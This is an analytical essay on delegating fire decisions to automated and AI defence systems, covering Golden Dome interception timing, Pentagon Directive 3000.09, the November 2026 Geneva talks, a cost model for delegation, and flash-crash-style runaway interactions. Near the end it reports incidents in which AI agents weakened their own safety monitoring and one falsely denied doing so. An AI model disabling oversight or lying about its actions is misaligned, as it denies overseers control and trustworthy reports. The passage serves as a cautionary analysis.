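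In *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), the American Physical Society, a professional body of physicists, calculated the time available to intercept two North Korean missiles, the liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 and the solid-fuel Hwasong-18, whose fuel burns faster. Satellites would detect a Hwasong-15 about 45 seconds after launch. A computer would need another 20 seconds to estimate its path and aim an interceptor, and the last useful hit would come 285 seconds after launch. For the Hwasong-18, the computer could aim after 45 seconds, and the last useful hit would come at 165 seconds.

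interceptor's flight time = last useful hit − time when the computer can aim − time for a decision

Hwasong-15: 285 − 65 − 0 = 220 seconds

Hwasong-18: 165 − 45 − 0 = 120 seconds

Every second an officer spends deciding leaves the interceptor less time to fly, which shortens its reach. Interceptors in orbit pass over North Korea only briefly, so if each has a shorter reach, the United States needs more of them to keep one in range.

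| Missiles launched together | Time for a decision | Flight time left | Interceptors needed in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | None | 220 seconds | 400 |
| One Hwasong-15 | 30 seconds | 190 seconds | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | None | 220 seconds | 4,000 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 30 seconds | 190 seconds | 5,500 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | None | 120 seconds | 16,000 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 30 seconds | 90 seconds | 36,000 |

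The number of interceptors needed rises so steeply because the area each one can cover grows roughly with the square of its flight time. The real numbers would be higher, since the estimates leave Alaska and many northern cities undefended and assume that no interceptor fails.

With a Patriot battery, the speed of the missile and the range of the radar largely fix the time for judgment. With interceptors in orbit, whether a person has time to decide depends partly on money, because designers can allow more time by adding interceptors. Allowing thirty seconds for a decision against ten Hwasong-18s requires 20,000 extra interceptors. The society's estimates, based on prices from 2012, put these at about $20 million to $33 million each, or $400 billion to $650 billion in total. Launches have become far cheaper since then, and the society thinks this could cut costs by a factor of ten or more.

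A rival can take the time away again by building missiles that burn faster. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) modelled a missile that burns for only 100 seconds. If the defence needed 45 seconds to detect it, assess it and fire, the interceptor would have 55 seconds to reach it. They also considered a defence that fires within 15 seconds of launch. It would need much better sensors and a highly automated command system, and they found that it would leave "functionally no decision time".

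An officer may have more time to stop a shot than to approve one. An interceptor fired immediately could fly for up to two minutes towards a Hwasong-18, and longer towards a Hwasong-15. If engineers gave it an abort command like Patriot's, an officer could use that time to check what the target was. Aborting would waste an interceptor and leave a temporary gap in the shield, a small loss compared with hitting the wrong rocket. The officer would be on the loop, with all the weaknesses of that position, but would have more time than the tactical director near Karbala had.

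### Human control in peacetime, automation in a crisis

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, described its command system at a conference on 14 September 2026. He said it can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, but commanders can automate more of it as a threat speeds up. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), who quote him in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme but object that he did not say who sets the level of automation. Somebody has to judge whether the threat has accelerated and decide which shots the system may then take alone.

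The cases of Stark and the F/A-18 near Karbala partly support their objection, since in each a weapon was in the wrong mode when it mattered. A sliding scale would give commanders many more settings to get wrong.

Guetlein's plan also fits poorly with one of the shield's stated purposes. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the shield is meant to stop strikes on the country's leaders and launches by rogue actors. Such attacks could easily come as a surprise, when the system would still be waiting for a person to approve firing. Unless the government pays for enough interceptors to allow that wait, the boost-phase layer will be weakest against an attack it is meant to stop.

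Officials also want AI to speed up the assessment, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*. This need not remove the person from the decision to fire. The American Physical Society suggests that machine learning and better sensors might estimate a missile's path sooner, though nobody has measured by how much. If software made the assessment ten seconds faster, designers could give the officer that extra time to decide, or they could save a great deal of money by buying fewer interceptors.

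### The programme in late 2026

Golden Dome's first large tests concentrated on software and on the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Twelve companies hold agreements worth up to $3.2 billion to build prototype space interceptors by 2028. Gopalaswamy and Dant searched the contract awards for a rule for firing on a sensor's report and for a test to prove that rule, and found neither. The software tests may have covered part of this, but testing whether a message reaches a weapon does not establish when the weapon should fire.

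Money is the more immediate problem. By August the programme had committed 90 per cent of its funding, according to Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026). The same month its leader warned that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made the funding a priority, as Novelly (2026) reported in *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*. In *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*, Waterman (2026) reports that a former defence official doubts the shield will outlast Trump's presidency, because of its expected $1 trillion price, partisan disputes and its close association with him.

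Some experts doubt that the orbital part can work. Michael Griffin, who headed Pentagon research under Trump, was one of two former officials who dismissed the idea in Defense Daily's *Boost-Phase Missile Defense From Space Almost Impossible, Former Trump Officials Say*. If they are right, who approves each shot will matter mainly for the later layers, where people have more time.

### What Directive 3000.09 allows

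The main American rule is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. Paul Scharre's group drafted it, and the Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person in the loop. What is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation.

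The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. Senior Pentagon officials must normally approve such a weapon before development begins and again before it enters service. Their review covers matters such as testing, safeguards against failure and compliance with the law. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need.

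Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review. The exemption that matters most here covers a supervised system that meets all of these conditions in the 2023 text:

- It engages objects such as missiles, and does not select people as targets.
- It provides local defence, for instance of a base or ship with people on board.
- It is responding to an attack that leaves very little time or that could overwhelm the defenders by its size.

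The exemption covers Phalanx and much of what Aegis and Patriot do. It has a reasonable basis, because these weapons protect people who may otherwise die within seconds, and they fire over a limited area. Such systems still need testing and legal review. But the condition about targets offers less protection than it seems, because software can misclassify an aircraft as a missile, as Patriot's did with the Tornado.

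Golden Dome's orbital layer would probably not qualify for the exemption in its automatic mode. Firing at rockets over Asia to protect a continent is hardly local defence, and an operator who cannot intervene in time is not really supervising the system. Senior officials would have to review it, but they could approve it.

The directive is Pentagon policy, so a defence secretary can change it without a vote in Congress. The defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any change within 30 days. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, however autonomous they are.

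Treaties add few limits. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited missile defences in space, but the United States left it in 2002. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not conventional interceptors. Several governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but those promises do not cover a conventional shield.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

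On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to work on rules for autonomous weapons over the next two years. They are to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The treaty already restricts arms such as blinding lasers, and its members had been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade.

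The agreement does not settle whether the rules will be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding law, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations to limit machines that kill without human control, but did not get them. The meeting's Swiss chair called the outcome a significant achievement. Campaigners called it a watered-down delay, and Brazil's ambassador said technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

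Both descriptions are partly true. A deadline for a text is more than the talks had produced before, but all 128 member states must agree to the result, so any one of them can block it. Some observers want to move the work to another forum. A treaty made elsewhere could be stricter, but the countries building the most advanced weapons could stay out of it.

In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged governments during the talks to "preserve meaningful human control over the use of force". Since 2021 it has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and limiting the targets, duration, area and scale of the rest. A ship's gun that shoots only at incoming missiles could meet such limits. The limits on area and duration would be much harder to meet for a shield that covers much of the globe and never switches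 off.

### The arguments over automatic fire

Supporters of a national shield want it to stop small attacks as well as large ones. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank, argues that the United States needs defences against limited strikes meant to frighten its people or influence its leaders. Gopalaswamy and Dant argue for automation because, in a large attack, several interceptors might be able to reach each of hundreds of missiles. Software would have to divide the targets among the interceptors within seconds, which no group of officers could do shot by shot. The two writers propose writing the rules in advance and practising them long before anyone needs them.

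One proposed model is Israel's warning system, in which a radar detection can trigger an alert within seconds with no person involved. The comparison supports setting rules in advance more than it supports automatic fire, because a false shot from orbit, unlike a false siren, could destroy another country's rocket, perhaps one carrying astronauts.

Stein and colleagues object to very fast firing mainly because it could lead the system to attack peaceful space launches or research rockets. Suppose that other countries launch 150 large rockets a year and the software mistakes one in 1,000 for an attack (both figures are invented). It would fire at a harmless rocket about once every seven years, whereas no country has ever launched a long-range missile at the United States. Advance notice of launches would prevent many of these errors, but only if the software received it. The Patriot battery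 that shot down the Tornado had never received its Mode 1 codes.

A rival could also cause false engagements on purpose. Stein and colleagues suggest that China might regularly launch cheap rockets with the heat signature of a nuclear missile to use up the interceptors. The American Physical Society estimates that fresh interceptors would take about 200 seconds to orbit into place. A real missile launched during that gap would have a better chance of getting through.

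Even a shield that never fired by mistake might alarm China. The society points out that a constellation built against North Korea would also threaten China's nuclear missiles, and that its interceptors could attack satellites. Chinese planners might fear that the United States would strike first and use the shield against the few missiles that survived. If American commanders made the system more automatic during a crisis, even as a precaution, it could look like preparation for such a strike.

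Publishing the firing rules might calm that fear, much as Drexler hoped inspections of an active shield would. But a rival would learn from the rules what kind of decoy makes the system fire. Inspectors would also find interceptors that can destroy satellites, whatever the software's instructions were at the time.

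## Whether the lessons carry over to an AI shield

The lessons from the older weapons about automatic fire are mixed. Hawley warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode but recommends using it against a mass attack. A short calculation shows why these views are consistent. The same calculation applies to any AI shield, whether it protects a ship or a computer network.

### When delegation pays

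Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing between a person and a machine by the expected cost of their errors. The comparison needs each one's rate of misses and false alarms, the cost of each kind of error, and how likely a real failure was to begin with. For a weapon, it gives a simple rule. Let the machine fire if

*p* × *M* × *m* > (1 − *p*) × *F* × *f*

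- *p* is the chance that an alarm is real.
- *M* is the loss from a missed engagement.
- *m* is the machine's reduction in misses: the share of real threats a crew would miss, minus the share the machine would miss.
- *F* is the loss from a false engagement.
- *f* is the machine's increase in false engagements: the share of harmless alarms the machine would fire on, minus the share a crew would fire on.

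The left side is the average harm that delegation prevents per alarm, and the right side is the harm it adds.

Suppose a crew misses 40 per cent of real threats and the machine misses 10 per cent, while the crew fires on 1 per cent of harmless alarms and the machine on 3 per cent. A miss costs 100 units of harm. A false engagement costs 200, because the victim may be an airliner. (All these figures are invented.)

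| | Ship under mass attack | Quiet watch |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an alarm is real | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Harm prevented per alarm | 0.5 × 100 × 0.30 = 15 | 0.00025 × 100 × 0.30 = 0.0075 |
| Harm added per alarm | 0.5 × 200 × 0.02 = 2 | 0.99975 × 200 × 0.02 ≈ 4 |
| Better choice | The machine | The crew |

The machine performs equally well in both columns, and so does the crew. Under attack, delegation prevents more than seven times the harm it adds, but on the quiet watch it adds more than 500 times the harm it prevents. With these figures, the machine is the better choice when more than about 12 per cent of alarms are real.

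A bored crew might do worse on a quiet watch than the table assumes, as Stark's did. But even if the crew missed every threat, the harm prevented would rise only to 0.0225 per alarm.

The machine's advantage may also be small when threats arrive one at a time. In *Army of None*, Scharre describes a crew at the Navy's Aegis training centre manually taking a simulated target from identification to launch in well under a minute. The fully automatic setting, called Auto-Special, took a few seconds. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the centre, thought manual control worked well against one or two missiles. When many arrive from several directions, a watch of ten or twelve people can miss some. Aegis captains therefore prepare separate firing rules for ordinary conditions and for saturation attacks, which is roughly in line with the calculation.

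*f* is the hardest number to measure. Patriot's wrong shots were so rare that testers would have needed tens of thousands of flights to measure their rate. If a machine made fewer errors of both kinds than its crew, *f* would be negative and delegation would be the better choice at any base rate. Much of the disagreement about AI shields is about whether a machine can now do this.

### What an undo function is worth

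A reversible action does less harm when it is wrong, which lowers *F*. The next table changes only the loss from a false engagement, using rough examples.

| Loss from a false engagement (a miss costs 100) | Possible example | Delegation pays if more than this share of alarms is real |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Shooting down an airliner | 1 in 8.5 |
| 20 | Shooting down one's own unmanned drone | 1 in 76 |
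| 2 | Cutting an office off from its network for a day | 1 in 750 |
| 0.2 | Blocking one computer for a few minutes | 1 in 7,500 |

In the bottom row, delegation is worthwhile even when an attack is unlikely. This is the best argument for letting AI defend networks before letting it fire missiles, and it explains why the US Army wants an undo function for its defensive agents.

Even small losses add up over many alarms. Suppose a national shield handles a million alarms a day, of which 1 in 4,000 is real. Each day it would stop 75 more attacks than people would, and wrongly block about 20,000 more computers. If each wrong block does 0.2 units of harm, the shield prevents 7,500 units of harm and adds about 4,000. But if the office that lifts the blocks falls behind, and the average harm per block rises above about 0.375 units, the shield does more harm than good. Some harm may also be irreversible,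 as when a hospital loses access to its records during an emergency.

Someone also has to notice errors quickly. In 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital switched on new software that failed to register completed trades and kept repeating them. The developers had not installed a kill switch. The firm lost $460 million in the 45 minutes it took engineers to stop the program.

In *Army of None*, Scharre argues that the important question about an autonomous weapon is how much damage it could do before a person can step in. He calls the argument that machines may err less often than people a red herring, which is too strong, because error rates determine how many people die in an ordinary year. But an average error rate doesn't show the risk that identical machines will fail together. If 50 batteries each have an independent 2 per cent chance of a false engagement during some unusual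 event, about one will probably fire. If they instead share a fault that the event has a 2 per cent chance of triggering, usually none will fire, but occasionally all 50 will. The expected number of wrong shots is one in both cases, but 50 at once could start a war.

### Perrow and the high-reliability reply

The normal accidents theory that Ding applied to White's death comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought serious accidents were inevitable in some systems, however carefully people ran them. PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a short notice of Perrow's book for specialists in patient safety, names the two causes as complexity and "tight coupling", which leaves no time to stop a failure from spreading. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the first run of failures took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed and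 two hours to discover that another was stuck open. Some of the corrections they made in the meantime made sense only given what their faulty indicators showed.

Scharre thinks the Patriot shootdowns fit Perrow's theory of normal accidents, partly because they had different causes. Narrower missile-classification criteria might have saved the Tornado but would not have saved White's F/A-18, which Patriot misclassified as a different kind of threat. Perrow advised accepting the risk of systems prone to such accidents, shutting them down or redesigning them radically.

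The best example for Perrow's critics, who hold the rival theory of high-reliability organisations, is the US Navy's submarine force. It lost 16 boats outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. After USS Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy set up a programme called SUBSAFE to inspect every safety-critical part throughout a submarine's life. An admiral told Congress in 2003 that no certified submarine had been lost. (USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968, was not certified.) At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in those 40 years. Better submarines must account for some of the improvement, but hardly all of it.

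*High reliability organizations* (2019) lists practices that such organisations share, including independent channels of communication, authority for the people closest to the danger, constant training, and learning from near-misses. Aegis crews have a good way to learn from near-misses. When a ship arrives in a new area, the crew switches on its automatic firing rules while a hardware key keeps power from the weapons. If a rule would have fired on a passing airliner, the crew finds out without harming anyone. Operators could test an AI shield the same way, by letting it make decisions for months without acting on them, and this would be the easiest way to estimate *f*.

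The key is less of a safeguard once the ship's crew expects a fight. With Auto-Special on, turning the key allows a missile to launch almost at once, as readying the launchers did near Karbala. The arrangement worked at the training centre because everyone in the room knew what the key would do.

Scott Sagan, the Stanford professor who studied nuclear false alarms, expected the American nuclear arsenal to support the optimists, because no weapon had detonated by accident. But he found a long series of close calls and "reluctantly" sided with Perrow. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also doubt that the optimists' findings are much use for complex, high-risk systems. One problem is that a reliable system can still be unsafe, as with the launcher near Karbala, which did exactly what its designers intended.

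Perrow's claim has a weakness too, because its defenders can cite any accident as evidence for it and attribute a long safe record to luck. "Inevitable" could also mean an accident every month or one every 50 years, and applying the delegation rule would lead to very different decisions in those two cases.

Scharre takes a middle position. He credits the Aegis community with managing a dangerous system well, "at least during peacetime", but points out that careful organisations depend on daily practice in the conditions they will face. In war those conditions change, and an enemy tries to make the system fail. A fully autonomous weapon also lacks the people who would normally adapt to a surprise. Six years later, Gettysburg fired at friendly jets, which fits his argument.

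His argument applies better to some AI shields than to others. Network defenders get plenty of practice, since the US government recorded more than 70,000 incidents on its own systems in 2015, or about 190 a day. An organisation could learn from its errors in handling them and bring the error rate down. The crew of a shield in orbit would get much less practice, because it might wait decades for its first real missile.

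### What would stay the same

Several causes of the old failures do not depend on the kind of software. Major attacks will stay rare compared with harmless events, so even an accurate AI will face the same base-rate problem that produced Patriot's 18 per cent. The AI will also depend on transponders, data links and other people's records. On Gettysburg, a much more capable program using the same faulty equipment would still have lacked the late IFF replies, although it could have identified the fault if it had detected that known friendly aircraft were missing too.

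The Soviet Union had a similar problem in the 1980s with a system called VRYAN, which Scharre described to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025. VRYAN was supposed to predict an American surprise attack from signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks. KGB officers had an incentive to send in reports, and much of the information they sent was bogus. Good analysis of that information would only have made the results look more convincing.

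It will probably also remain unclear who has authority over these systems. Golden Dome's planners have not yet said who decides when the shield becomes more automatic. An AI that defends networks owned by thousands of companies would need permission from many more people than a missile battery does.

Supervisors will also get less practice as the machine takes over more of the work. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems of its human operators instead of removing them. *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* raises a similar worry about soldiers who no longer learn to navigate or communicate without computers. It accepts automation where speed is critical, but warns that a single successful hack could turn a whole fleet of machines against its owner, whereas a soldier who changes sides does only local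 damage. It proposes keeping people trained and older equipment working. That would cost money every year for skills and equipment that may never be needed, and the Army's record with Patriot training suggests such spending is hard to sustain.

### What present AI changes

The main objection to applying these lessons to an AI shield is that Patriot and Aegis followed fixed rules. Patriot's computer could not account for the possibility that an object descending near an allied air base was an allied aircraft. A current AI model could use the airfield's schedule, the broken data link and the missing IFF codes, then report that it was unsure. It would also be unlikely to misread an airline timetable in a dark room, as happened on Vincennes. Scharre concedes that a more advanced Patriot might have held fire on ambiguous targets, and that a warning system with knowledge of American nuclear doctrine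 might have flagged the alert as doubtful, as Petrov did.

The evidence is also one-sided. Accident reports leave out the harmless tracks that a machine correctly ignored and most of the operators who correctly doubted a machine, so a reader who knew only those reports would greatly overestimate how often delegation fails. The reports also leave out crews who wrongly overruled a machine.

Both points are good, and together they make it plausible that an AI shield could commit fewer errors of both kinds on the traffic it normally handles. It is much less clear that it would do so during an attack unlike anything in its training. Scharre told Rodriguez that AI systems often perform badly in such situations, and that nobody knows what the data from a surprise attack would look like. Lindsay argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that AI has succeeded in commerce because companies have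 abundant data and many chances to practise, while wars are rare and confusing. Although models have improved enormously since Lindsay wrote, surprise attacks have not become more common.

An attacker will also try to mislead the AI. In the 2010s the AI researcher Jeff Clune and colleagues produced images that looked like static or wavy lines to people, but image-recognition networks labelled them as a cheetah or a peacock with over 99 per cent confidence. Clune explained this to Scharre with a field of dots, darker on the left and lighter on the right. A network learns to draw a line between the dark dots and the light ones. When asked for the darkest possible dot, it picks a point infinitely far to the left, far from any dot it was trained on, with very high confidence. Training the network to reject particular fooling images did not help, because there were always more.

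Those networks are old, and their failures are little guide to how often a current model would be fooled. The more lasting lesson is that different networks can make the same mistakes. Networks that the team had not used to make the images gave the same wrong answers. If two AI models learned from similar data, one may confirm the other's mistake, much as two Patriot batteries did near Karbala, so a second model's agreement does not necessarily give a shield independent confirmation.

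Interpreting instructions brings a different risk, because an AI can decide, as a fixed rule cannot, that its orders cover more than they say. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI described two incidents in October 2026 in which its agents read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely told its user that it had not removed the monitor. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence, but had no satisfying explanation. Two incidents are too few to estimate an error rate, and neither agent controlled a weapon. But rules of engagement are also written instructions, and phrases such as "hostile intent" need interpretation. The false denial is a reason not to rely on a model's own account of what it did. Scharre warns against relying even on honest explanations, because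 they may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

An AI allowed only to withhold fire, or to warn the crew that a target looks mislabelled, could still put its grasp of context to use. But it could cause missed engagements, so it would suit quiet periods better than mass attacks.

### When two automatic systems react to each other

None of the targets in the shootdowns responded with an automatic weapon, so the cases provide little evidence about what happens when two shields respond to each other.

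In a harmless example, two booksellers on Amazon used software to price the same biology book. Once a day, one program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's. A few hours later, the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first one's.

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

The price therefore rose by about 27 per cent a day, though both rules were simple and neither program malfunctioned. At that rate a $100 book passes $23 million in 52 days, and this one peaked at $23,698,655.93 before somebody noticed.

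The stock market crash of 6 May 2010 was faster and more complicated. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' account. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program was set to target sales of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* notes that the trader could have managed the sale personally.

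High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, which in Scharre's account made the fund's program sell faster. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings. By 2:45:28 fewer than 1 per cent of the morning's buy orders were left. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

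Experts still argue over what caused the crash, and a London trader later admitted manipulating the same market that day. But Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-speed traders bought and sold in the same pattern during the crash as on the previous three days. Testing each program alone on an ordinary day would probably not have exposed the danger.

Scharre fears a "flash war", in which opposing automatic weapons react to each other faster than their commanders can follow. An early version of the argument, published in Defense One (2015), described a person in the loop as a "human circuit breaker". Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of new weapons, gave Scharre the example of two countries' machines patrolling the same border, each permitted to escalate in self-defence and linked to other systems.

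Bradford Tousley, an official at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, was less worried. He told Scharre that even a hypersonic weapon takes 20 minutes to fly 700 miles, which gives people time to react. He made an exception for electronic and computer warfare, where a bad event can take milliseconds. His argument is convincing for ships and aircraft, but less so for Golden Dome, whose interceptors may have to launch within seconds. His exception also implies that the risk of a runaway exchange is greatest in computer defence, where the case for delegation otherwise looks strongest.

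The delegation rule can take this into account. Suppose every wrong action has a chance *q* of provoking another from the opposing system, which may provoke another in turn. One error then leads on average to

1 ÷ (1 − *q*) wrong actions

If *q* is 50 per cent, that is two. If *q* is 90 per cent, it is ten, and the loss from the brief block rises from 0.2 units to 2. Delegation would then be worthwhile only if more than 1 alarm in 750 were real. On the quiet watch only 1 in 4,000 is real, so the decision should go back to a person.

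Markets have two protections that opposing armies lack. After the crash, exchanges and regulators cancelled tens of thousands of trades made at absurd prices. American regulators also added circuit breakers for individual shares, which stop trading for five minutes if a price stays outside a set band for more than 15 seconds. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania presents these as a model for military AI. But an exchange can halt every trader at once, and Scharre argued in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no such fail-safe. A country that pauses alone may leave itself open to attack.

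It can still limit its own system. A network shield could stop after a set number of blocks against one country until a person renewed its permission, or it could keep blocking incoming traffic but never strike back at the source. An attacker could exploit the first limit by using decoys to use up the allowed blocks. Both limits would reduce *q* without requiring the other side's agreement.
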